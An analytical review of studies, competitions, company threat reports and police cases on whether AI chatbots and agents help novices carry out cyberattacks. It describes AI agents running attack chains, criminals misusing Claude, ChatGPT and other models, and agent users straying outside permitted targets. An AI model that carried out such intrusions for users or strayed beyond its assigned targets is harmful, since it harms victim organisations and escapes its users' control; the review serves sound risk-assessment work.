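In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both the higher score and more findings. If the agent made no difference, each pair would be a coin toss, and a result this lopsided would occur in about one in 2,500 studies. The trial could be this conclusive at a quarter of the size of RAND's because the effect was large and pairing removed some of the variation between people. The researchers also used a graded score, which records partial progress that a pass-or-fail measure misses.

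The agent made the most difference to whether people got into the internal network. The three who got in without AI had findings on an average of 8 systems, compared with 7.8 for the 13 who got in with the agent. This resembles the onboarding pattern in RAND's trial, since the agent's users didn't get further once they were inside. But the comparison group was only three people, who were probably unusually skilled.

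Skilled people working without AI still achieved things that the agent's users did not. One of them earned the highest score in the study. Two entered the internal network by a route that nobody with the agent managed to use, and the group made 16 distinct findings that the agent's users missed, including one of the most serious kind. Of the 13 agent users who got in, 12 used the same entry point. People who share a tool may end up trying the same things.

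When the researchers ran the agent alone, it scored 76 points, above the average for either group, but it didn't get into any internal system. It spent its time on one vulnerable application and found many weaknesses that didn't help it get further. Some participants did better by moving the agent to another target. One participant rejected the agent's assessment that it had run out of options, asked it to look more widely, and eventually got in, while another accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

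*Beyond Automation* interprets the contrast as a sign that people and agents can achieve more together than either can alone. The comparison is weak because the paper reports only one run of the agent by itself. Even if the agent could get in on 65% of its attempts, the rate its human users achieved, a single run would fail about one time in three. The accounts of people redirecting the agent are better evidence that skill mattered, although the study had too few inexperienced testers to show how much skill is needed.

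The agent's users also had to deal with its mistakes. Expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the agent users' findings, compared with about a fifth of those from the group without AI. Some reports named the wrong machine or overstated what the tester had demonstrated. Of the 20 agent users, 15 went outside the permitted targets at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without AI. That would be a serious failure for a professional. A criminal might not care about permission, but a user who can't keep an agent on its assigned targets has limited control over the attack.

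### Does AI bring novices up to expert level?

RAND's trial gave some indication that AI narrows the gap between novices and skilled people. Basque, Doria and colleagues tested this more directly for reverse engineering in *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use it to look for weaknesses, and defenders use it to study malware.

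Each of the 48 participants, 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts, analysed two programs designed to be about equally difficult. They had AI for one program, chosen at random, so the researchers could compare each person's performance with and without it. The AI was a set of functions inside a reverse-engineering tool, plus a chat window. Participants could choose among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were a generation behind those in RAND's trial.

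Participants wrote up how each program worked. The researchers scored each write-up out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding. Novices' rate rose by about 98% with AI, from roughly 0.04 points a minute to 0.07, and was then statistically indistinguishable from the experts' rate, which did not change significantly with AI.

Basque and colleagues conclude that AI lets novices understand programs at expert rates. Their evidence that novices improved is reasonably good, but the claim that they caught up with experts is less secure. With only 24 people in each group, the study could have missed quite a large difference between them, as the earlier example showed. It is also risky to conclude that novices gained more than experts because only the novices' change was statistically significant. Experts did slightly better with AI on average, and the study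 may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

The measure favours speed over completeness, although an attacker usually needs the whole solution. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate (0.10 points per minute) than someone who solves the whole problem in 100 minutes (0.08). Novices averaged 3.1 points out of 8 and experts 4.8 over both programs, including the one for which they had AI.

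The study's novices had an average of two years' experience with reverse engineering, and the researchers recruited mainly people who had already used AI for it, including students from courses on malware. So the results may not apply to someone who has never used a reverse-engineering tool.

AI helped most with the routine parts of a program. Experts who used it spent far less time on standard algorithms, which the models recognised easily, but more time on unusual code written for the exercise, so they finished no faster overall. Quick summaries were most useful when somebody first looked at a piece of code. The weakest performers tended to ask about the same piece repeatedly.

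AI was much worse at finding vulnerabilities, the part of the work that matters most for an attack. It suggested a nonexistent flaw to three participants, who reported it after spending more than three times as long as average on that code. People who used the vulnerability-finding function tended to understand the program less well, though some may have turned to it because they were already stuck.

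Novices did not all benefit equally. When Basque and colleagues ranked all participants by their rate of understanding with AI, novices took five of the top ten places and nine of the bottom ten. An average improvement of 98% can include both people who performed like experts and people who made almost no progress.

### Teams that chose to use AI

A hacking competition in November 2025 provided a much larger comparison. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, from March 2026, covers 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams without AI. The teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. They chose whether to enter with AI, so the event wasn't a controlled trial in the sense used here, although the company, which sells cybersecurity training, describes it as a controlled comparison.

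Press accounts differ on which teams AI helped most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams, whereas IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) described weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. Hack The Box led its own press release with elite teams' gains and cautioned about the supply of new talent.

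The report supports both emphases because it measures solve rates and speed. Teams with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times that of teams without it overall, but only 1.69 times in the top 5%. The speed advantage, by contrast, was larger among the strongest teams. Among teams that solved a given challenge, those with AI were 1.4 times faster overall and 4.1 times faster in the top 5%.

The speed figures have the same bias as RAND's because they leave out every team that failed. If AI helped weaker teams slowly solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, those slow solves would lower the AI teams' average speed, which could make AI look unhelpful to beginners when it was helping them. Help Net Security reported that AI teams were marginally slower on average, while the company reported that they were 43% faster. The two may have averaged the times differently; the company's report uses the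 median time for each challenge.

Hack The Box warns that junior staff may produce more with AI without learning much from the work or being able to check the output. This is a concern about training, and the competition didn't measure what anyone learned, so "hinders rookies" is a poor summary of the report.

The headline ratio of 3.2 also gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved, because the company calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and other teams solve it 20% of the time, while the rates for a harder challenge are 6% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 6, which average 4, but across the two challenges AI teams succeed only about 2.2 times as often. Simpler measures in the report show a smaller advantage. About 73% of AI teams (87) completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the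 others (441). Among teams that completed at least one, the average solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

The 3.2 figure covers all teams, including the elite ones, although Hack The Box uses it to describe early-career staff. The company also grouped teams by their ranking in the competition, which AI could have changed, so a team of beginners that did well because of its agent would count as highly skilled. If the top 5% refers only to AI teams, it contains just six of them.

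A later competition shows how strong self-selection can be. At Project Nightfall in 2026, 54 teams registered AI agents, and 33 of those teams were among the top 100, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Most of the agents belonged to the people who least needed help, so a simple comparison of teams with and without agents would have credited AI with skill that the teams already had.

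Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* compares results from different years instead. The median time at which teams solved challenges in its annual competition fell from 26.1 hours after the start in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. The company calls such figures "directional" because the number and mix of challenges changed, and the entrants may have changed too. The competitions are useful evidence that teams can do well with agents, but they can't show how much of that success was due to the agents.

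### What the results support for novices and for skilled users

The trials moderately support the claim that AI helps novices with early steps and with understanding unfamiliar code. How much it helps is uncertain, and "novice" covers both RAND's least skilled volunteers and people with two years of reverse engineering experience. No trial here shows that AI enabled novices to complete difficult attacks, and RAND's results are evidence against the idea that the chatbots of 2025 could do so.

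How much AI helps skilled users seems to depend more on the tool. Experts gained little from the AI functions that Basque and colleagues tested in 2024 and 2025, and RAND's technical participants had an uplift of only 5 points on the easiest chain. But the experienced testers in *Beyond Automation* gained a great deal from a 2026 agent. This may be because a chatbot mainly supplies knowledge, which experts already have, while an agent also supplies labour, and even experts have limited working hours. If so, whether AI narrows or widens the gap between novices and experts could change from year to year.

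RAND gave chatbots to a group that included novices, while the penetration-testing study gave an agent to experienced people on a different exercise. Because the studies differed in several ways at once, the larger effect in the penetration-testing study could come from the agent, the users' skill or a combination of the two. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning novices and experts to work with a chatbot, with an agent or without AI, all on the same targets.

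*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes closer to testing the missing combination of a novice and an agent. It followed one inexperienced tester for almost a year as they used an agent on a past competition, and compared the tester with the 29 original contestants. But a study of one person can't separate the agent's contribution from that person's talent or a year of practice. Sperisen and colleagues instead gave RAND's original challenges to an agent with very little human help.

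## The view that agents have put attacks within reach of novices

The strongest argument for this view is that an agent runs the commands and deals with the errors itself. If it can also plan the attack, its user needs little more than a target and a motive. Most of the evidence from forums and trials is about the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, so it can't rule this out. Supporters can also point to criminals who already use agents, some of them apparently without much skill.

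### RAND's challenges, with an agent in place of the volunteers

In June 2026 Sperisen and colleagues reported that they had given the challenges from RAND's trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The trial's volunteers had almost never completed the harder challenges, even with AI.

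The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The researchers stepped in only to get past processes that had stopped responding. They concluded that the harder attacks were now open to anyone who could install Claude Code, and that chatbots were making installation easier too. They also thought it reasonable to assume that unskilled people could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

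But researchers ran the agent, and no novices took part. The test measured what the agent can do, and any claim about how much it helps a novice is an inference from that.

This inference is fairly strong. If only 60% of novices managed to install the agent and point it at the right target, and it then succeeded 90% of the time, about 54% of novices would complete a challenge that almost nobody completed before. The uplift would disappear only if novices wasted nearly all of the agent's ability.

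The inference is weaker for attacks on real networks. RAND's researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and a flag showed them when the agent had found it. A novice attacking a company has neither advantage, and may not be able to tell whether an agent is making slow progress or is stuck. In *Beyond Automation*, experienced testers often steered an agent into an internal network that it hadn't reached alone. The agent had only one unaided run, with a different model from RAND's, but the result suggests that simple prompts may not be enough for larger targets.

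Sperisen and colleagues also recommend that future tests include active defenders, whom AI may be helping too.

RAND changed the models, the interface and the people in charge between its two studies, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from using an agent. The low cost also needs a small qualification, because in one case a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a danger in itself, since a company that only partly cleans up after one attack could make the next one cheaper.

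### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

RAND's test involved no criminals, but Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied people who had tried to misuse Claude. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched summaries of what each account had done to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of malicious activity. About 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code.

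Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the other parts of the risk rating (r = 0.28). They conclude that the population of AI-assisted attackers is growing and moving towards riskier activities "without requiring the actors themselves to become any more skilled".

If that is right, it is important evidence that skill no longer limits what criminals can do. But the conclusion depends on what the rating measures and which accounts the study included.

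The rating is a score from 0 to 100 with three components:

Risk score = threat profile of the user + contribution of the model + observed or potential impact

Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any component makes the total risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead to catch worrying cases early, including those where one component is missing or unclear. One of their examples is a user who gets Claude to produce working malware but has no known victim.

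If each component ran from 0 to 10, a user with clear criminal intent (8) who got a lot of help from the model (8) but had no identified impact (0) would score 16 out of 30 by addition and 0 by multiplication. The additive score is a sensible way to decide which accounts deserve attention, but Guru and colleagues state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will work. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore means that a larger share of the accounts worried Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether more of their users broke into anything.

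### How the rise could happen without a change in offenders

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. It could in principle explain all of it.

Suppose that 1,000 offenders used Claude in each half of the year, and that 200 of them behaved in ways that would earn a rating of medium or higher. In the first half, Anthropic catches 10% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800, so 20 of the 60 accounts in the study, or 33%, rate medium or higher. In the second half, Anthropic gets better at spotting the worrying behaviour and catches 25% of the 200, but still only 5% of the rest. Now 50 of the 90 accounts rate medium or higher, so the share has risen to 56% even though the offenders behaved the same way in both halves.

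The selection of accounts could have a similar effect. The researchers chose the 832 from the accounts Anthropic banned because there was enough detail to map. An agent's session contains the commands it ran, so it probably leaves more to analyse than a few questions to a chatbot. If more offenders switched to agents during the year, or if investigators began writing fuller summaries of serious cases, the mix of selected accounts would have changed even if the offenders' aims had not.

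There is some evidence of a real change in behaviour. From the first half of the year to the second, observations of users looking for accounts on a system they had entered rose by 8.9%, and those of automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Observations of attack tool development fell by 12%, and those of phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are consistent with people moving from preparing attacks to carrying them out. But the changes are modest, the typical account still used Claude for 16 techniques, and a company that improved its detection of live attacks would see the same pattern.

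More capable models could also have raised the scores of people who asked for the same things as before, because the model's contribution is part of the score. That would be a real effect of AI, but the study can't separate it from the effects of detection and selection.

### Does skill still matter among the banned users?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common. For r = 0.28 this is about 8%, so you could predict very little about the rest of a banned user's score from how skilled that user was.

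Skill may matter more among all offenders than among the accounts studied, because the way accounts enter a study can weaken a correlation. Suppose 400 offenders use an AI tool. Half are skilled and half do something very harmful, with 150 offenders in both groups and another 150 in neither. The correlation between skill and harm is 0.5. Suppose the company notices everybody who is skilled or very harmful, but only 30 of the 150 who are neither. Among the accounts it studies, the correlation falls to about 0.13. Unskilled offenders who do little harm are easy to overlook, and leaving them out makes skill look less important than it is.

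Errors in judging skill would also weaken the correlation. Anthropic sees what people ask Claude to do, which is an imperfect guide to what they could do without it. An expert who is happy to delegate may write the same low-effort prompts as a beginner.

The study's high risk scores also don't easily support the idea that agents are especially helpful, because people who used only the chat interface had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used agents. The scores may be similar because they measure concern, and somebody can make an equally alarming request through either interface.

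What people used Claude for is perhaps more informative. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used it to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to others inside a network, a step that often determines whether a break-in becomes a serious breach. Those 54 had risk scores about 10 points higher on average than the rest. The other offenders may have moved through networks without Claude, or Anthropic may have banned them before they got that far, but many may never have got in. Guru and colleagues report seeing more low- and mid-skill users in live operations during the second half of the year. This would be the most direct evidence that novices can now carry out attacks, but they don't give numbers.

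### Small groups and unskilled people

Anthropic made its boldest claim about skill three months later. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

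Anthropic defines uplift in the report as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. Researchers use a similar definition in trials, but the report has no control group. Instead, the company judges what the same operation would have taken a year earlier and compares that with what the attacker did. It also says the cases "aren't typical misuse", because it picked the most notable and novel ones. They show what some people managed to do with AI, but not how often others failed.

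The backgrounds of the people involved don't give much support to the heading. The table leaves out a Russian espionage operation.

| Who was involved | What they did with Claude | What Anthropic reports about their background |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | In one case, got from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours | Linked to an established criminal collective |
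| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days | Had earlier broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms |
| A Chinese-speaking espionage group | Targeted about 50 organisations and searched security products for unknown flaws | Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics | No account of earlier skill |

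Most of these people had relevant training or experience. The hacktivist is the only possible novice, and Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers. But the company doesn't establish what the hacktivist could do before using Claude.

The cases are much better evidence that AI reduces the number of people an operation needs than that it lets novices carry out attacks. Anthropic argues that each campaign would until recently have required many skilled operators, and reports that agents did nearly all the work in one of the ShinyHunters breaches. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* rightly emphasizes that the actors are small, which the cases do show. An experienced person who can do the work of ten is a serious problem for defenders, but a different one from many beginners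 becoming able to attack.

Anthropic also cautions that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money, and that several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. So we can't rule out from the report that human skill was important in the worst cases.

The company had described less skilled attackers a year earlier. The clearest example in Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* is a seller in the UK who used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic inferred from the seller's use of Claude that they appeared unable to write the encryption or fix problems without it. The report doesn't describe any attacks that used the ransomware.

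The same report describes an attacker who used Claude Code in a data-theft and extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. This attacker's skill is harder to judge. Anthropic saw the case as a sign that attackers no longer need skill to match the complexity of their attacks, but the attacker had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests at least some familiarity with the work. In another case, a Russian-speaking malware developer knew well how Windows works but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Heavy use of AI is therefore weak evidence that somebody lacks skill.

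### Google's zero-day case

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had a working exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. The flaw was in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use the exploit on a large number of targets. Having such an exploit would once have suggested a very capable attacker. Google believes this was the first zero-day exploit it had seen that an attacker developed with AI.

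Google's researchers were highly confident that AI helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. They based this on the code, which contained textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked AI for the code. Google adds that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that conventional scanning tools tend to miss and language models are good at noticing.

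Hughes and colleagues found no credible account on the forums of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability, so this case adds important field evidence. But it has little to do with novices. Google calls the criminals "prominent" and describes several of them working together. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login, so an attacker would also have needed a valid username and password. Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

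### Low skill, as judged from an attacker's own files

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a February report from Amazon's cloud business, describes the best-documented attacker with limited skill. The attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans, code and notes on a publicly accessible server, so they could judge the attacker's skill from these files, which are better evidence than a few prompts.

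They rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. This person, or very small group, could run standard hacking tools and used at least two commercial AI services for planning, coding and advice during attacks. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when a real system differed from the plan. The notes recorded repeated failures against patched or well-protected systems, and the attacker usually moved on to easier targets.

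In some ways this is what supporters of this view would predict. The attacker took over the central directory of user accounts at several organisations and targeted backup systems, which often happens shortly before a ransomware attack. These steps come later in an attack chain, and RAND's volunteers struggled with such chains.

But the attacker got through the firewalls by trying weak passwords on devices that didn't require a second proof of identity, and criminals have long used automated tools for this. Amazon believes that reaching the same scale without AI would have taken a much larger and more skilled team. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but not a measurement. "Low-to-medium" skill also covers people well above the least skilled volunteers in a trial. In this case, a modestly skilled attacker used AI to cause serious harm, mostly to organisations with poor security.

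A June 2026 news report sounds closer to RAND's prediction. According to *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a novice hacker breached 14 companies while the agents did the legwork, and left "gaping holes" in the work. If the description is accurate, this person did to real companies roughly what RAND's researchers did to practice targets. But the prompts don't establish how much the hacker knew, because a skilled person who had learned that the agent didn't need detailed instructions would probably write vague ones too.

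### The Seoul case and the meaning of "non-major"

In October 2026 police in Seoul announced what they called the country's first arrests over large-scale hacking with generative AI. They accused a group of seven of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals, private schools and golf courses. Police said AI was lowering the barrier to cybercrime. The headline of 박 (2026), *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, begins with the question of whether the age of "AI hacking for everyone" has arrived.

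The alleged ringleader, aged 32, had a degree in arts and sports rather than computing, and he told investigators that he had learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs, according to 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*. But he had also spent three years carrying out simulated attacks for a security company. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that he picked up his skills in that job. In most trials he would count as an experienced participant, and calling him a self-taught "non-major" greatly understates what he could already do.

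The case is more useful as a comparison of one person before and after adopting an agent. From September 2025 he looked for weaknesses with an ordinary scanning tool that he operated himself. At the end of August 2026 he began using a coding agent together with ARTEX, a freely available system that carries out penetration tests on its own. He allegedly broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days, compared with about 30 in the previous year, which is more than fifteen times as many per day.

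That ratio is an imprecise measure of uplift. 박 reports that his targeting became indiscriminate once he was using AI, so he may have attacked many more organisations and picked easier ones. Nobody has published the number of attempts, and he may have used some AI earlier. Even so, the agent probably accounts for a good part of such a large and sudden increase. But the increase was in volume, and the attacker already knew how to break into systems. The increase also did little for his income. The group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 companies, and one of them paid 300,000 won (about $230).

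Somebody also used ARTEX against at least five South Korean lenders around the start of October. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) describes clues that the security company CrowdStrike found in the attacker's AI sessions. The attacker had asked Claude Code to draft a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher, after first giving a birth date that would make the person 19. Nobody has verified either version. The attacker could be a professional, a student or somebody who invented both identities, so the case can't yet count for or against the claim about novices. The FBI has warned that hackers were using ARTEX to get into networks in under three hours (TechSpot, *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool*, 2026), but that can't count either way, because the tool's speed doesn't show how skilled its users were.

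### Teenagers arrested in Japan

Japanese police have arrested several teenagers who used ChatGPT in attacks. Some of them clearly had technical ability, so their age alone doesn't show that they were novices.

In February 2025, The Japan Times reported that three boys, aged 14 to 16, had admitted to breaking into the systems of the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The oldest led the development of a program that logged in to customers' accounts and signed up for new phone lines, and the program used ChatGPT. It needed stolen logins to work, and the boys are believed to have bought more than 3 billion usernames and passwords from a contact on Telegram, according to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025). Police suspect that they made ¥7.5 million by reselling the lines.

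In December 2025 Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old over the theft of about 7.25 million customer records from the Kaikatsu Club chain of internet cafés. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reported that he had made a program with ChatGPT. He told investigators that it was fun to find vulnerabilities in systems, which makes him sound like a hobbyist with some practice.

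The division of labour between attacker and AI is clearest in the case of a 15-year-old whom police suspect of cancelling more than 46,000 subscriptions to an anime streaming service. According to The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*, police said he found the weakness himself by analysing the service's network traffic, then used ChatGPT to develop a program that automated the attack. Finding the weakness needed more insight than the coding did, and he could perhaps have written the program without AI, given more time.

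So the police in these cases established that AI played a part, but not that the attacker was unskilled or couldn't have managed without it. The courts haven't settled the matter either. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reported that the first suspect in the Kaikatsu Club case was still going through a juvenile court hearing when police arrested a second in July 2026.

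None of the police or company investigations described here has shown that a complete beginner carried out a whole attack because of AI. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem, because RAND's test reflects the tools available in April 2026 and investigations take time. In the Seoul case, police began investigating in June after a victim complained and reached the alleged ringleader in October, a month and a half after he adopted agents. A beginner who started in the summer of 2026 may not have attracted attention yet. Court records will also rarely show whether the accused needed AI, because prosecutors have to prove what the accused did and have little reason to establish what they could have done without it.

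### The companies behind the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security products. A report about dangerous misuse can advertise how capable a model is and how carefully its developer monitors it. Security companies benefit when customers are worried. Google's report on the zero-day opens with an invitation to request a demonstration, and Amazon's recommendations include several of its own security products.

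The companies also have reasons to understate the problem. An AI developer that describes crimes committed with its product risks bad publicity, lawsuits and regulation. Each report includes reassurance about the company's own products. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its Gemini model, Amazon saw no sign that its cloud infrastructure was involved, and Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its most powerful models. These statements may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check them, and the companies can't report misuse they failed to detect.

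These incentives probably affect which cases people choose and how they describe them more than they affect the basic facts. Someone can turn "a former penetration tester used an agent to attack more companies" into "AI lets anyone hack" without inventing anything. Police can overgeneralize in the same way, as the Seoul case shows, even though they aren't selling anything.

The companies' best reply is that nobody else has the data. Conversations with a model show what a person asked for, what the model supplied and sometimes where the person got stuck, details that forum posts and damaged networks rarely reveal. Anthropic writes that it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services. If it stopped publishing, researchers would have to rely much more on what offenders choose to say about themselves.

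This is a good reason to use the reports, but it doesn't make the judgements about skill more reliable. Outsiders can confirm some of the other details. For instance, in July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of hotel Wi-Fi attacks that appear in Anthropic's September report. Microsoft's account helps establish that the attacks happened, but not how much Claude contributed or what the attackers could have done without it.

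Anthropic could make its evidence more useful without identifying anyone. It could publish the total number of accounts it banned in each period and apply the same detection methods to old and new data. It could also let outside researchers rate the skill of a random sample of users without knowing how much harm each had done. These steps would remove much of the doubt about whether the rise from 33% to 56% reflects a change in offenders or in Anthropic's detection.

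Even perfect records from one AI company would omit a good deal of misuse. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report spent a month using access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity looked like theirs. The attacker who targeted the South Korean lenders mainly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer has no account to ban and leaves no record with any AI company.

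## Whether trial results carry over to real offenders

The trials and the field studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because many of them concern different tools at different times.

| Study | Data from | Model and tool | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque and colleagues | 2024–2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others inside a reverse-engineering tool | 24 novices, 24 experts | Working out what two programs do | Novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98% |
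| Hughes and colleagues, main study | Nov 2022–Dec 2025 | Mostly chatbots | Members of open crime forums | Whatever they chose to do | Little sign of beginners succeeding |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Sept 2025–Jan 2026 | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others as chatbots | 157 novices and technical people | Attack chains in eight hours | 18-point gain for novices on the easiest chain, not significant; nearly all failed the harder ones |
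| Guru and colleagues | March 2025–March 2026 | Claude, mostly through Claude Code | 832 banned accounts | Preparing and carrying out attacks | Share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% |
| AWS | Jan–Feb 2026 | At least two commercial AI services | One attacker or small group of low to medium skill | Breaking into firewalls | More than 600 devices |
| Sperisen and colleagues | April 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No novices; researchers ran the agent | The challenges from RAND's trial | All solved, each in under an hour |
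| Hughes and colleagues, extension | Jan–July 2026 | Mostly Claude for coding, some agents | Members of open crime forums | Whatever they chose to do | Routine use for ordinary programming; beginners still complaining |
| *Beyond Automation* | 2026 | Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40 experienced testers | A simulated company network | Average score of 66 with the agent, 27 without |

RAND's trial and the forum study largely agree that the chatbots of 2025 gave beginners little help. The possible gain on RAND's easiest chain is consistent with the forum study, because a beginner could get further in a simple exercise and still have nothing worth showing on a forum.

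The trials and the evidence from criminal forums conflict mainly over the AI agents of 2026. RAND's agent test suggests that novices can now carry out the harder attacks, while beginners on the forums were still struggling to get anything useful out of AI. No trial in the table tested novices with a 2026 agent, so predicting how much agents will help unskilled offenders requires extrapolating from experiments with other people or other tools, and allowing for the differences between an experiment and a crime.

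Those differences don't all bias the measured uplift in the same direction. Uplift compares people who have AI with people who don't, so an unrealistic feature of a trial distorts it only if that feature affects one group more than the other.

### Volunteers, wages and the fear of arrest

Researchers can't recruit people who are planning a crime, so they study students, professionals and other volunteers instead. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in mid-2025, found that this was a recurring problem for research on misuse. Volunteers may lose interest much sooner than someone determined to break into a system. In Hack The Box's November 2025 competition, 379 of the 1,337 teams that registered to compete without AI never attempted a challenge, and neither did 36 of the 156 teams that registered with AI agents, according to Help Net Security.

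Trials probably overstate uplift on easy tasks because volunteers are weakly motivated. If AI helped RAND's novices partly by motivating them to carry on, a determined offender might have worked through the manuals without it. On hard tasks, trials could understate uplift, because a determined offender would keep working with the AI long after a volunteer had stopped. But many offenders aren't especially determined, and the forum members who asked for free access to criminal chatbots may be about as motivated as volunteers.

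How participants are paid may also affect the results. In the trial described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), most of the people doing written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. People on a flat wage have little reason to struggle with a problem, so a tool that saves effort may appear more useful in the trial than it would be to someone who would try hard anyway. Bonuses would be more realistic, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues point out.

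Even a generous bonus differs from criminal profit because volunteers can collect it as soon as they find the flag, whereas offenders who have broken into a company still have to turn that access into money. Trials therefore overstate how much more offenders would earn from a given increase in successful break-ins.

Volunteers also have no reason to fear arrest. Offenders have to hide who they are, and using a commercial AI model creates another record of their activity. Hughes and colleagues report that forum members knew police could use chatbots to watch them. Some members were also reluctant to launch AI-written attacks without testing them at length first. Precautions like these use up some of the time AI saves and probably deter some people altogether, so a trial without them overstates real uplift. The bias should be smaller for offenders who run a model on their own computer, where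 no company keeps a record.

### Eight hours or several months

RAND's volunteers had eight hours, while an offender can take months. A deadline can make a gain in speed look like a gain in ability. Suppose novices need 6 hours to carry out an attack with AI and 12 without it. In an eight-hour trial, everyone with AI would succeed and everyone in the control group would fail. Outside the trial, both groups would succeed, and AI would save six hours.

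But if an attack takes 20 hours with AI and is impossible without it, an eight-hour trial will show no uplift. RAND's trial could easily have missed such an effect on the harder chains, where nearly everyone failed. This is the more worrying mistake, because it concerns attacks that novices couldn't carry out without AI.

Longer trials are possible. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave volunteers 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. On one task, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. A short trial would have missed this difference, but a long one is harder to keep going. In this trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions.

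### Targets that don't fight back

Nobody is defending practice targets, so they usually make attacks look easier than they are. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argued that researchers can't judge risk well from tests of technical ability alone and also need to consider how attackers operate and what damage they could do.

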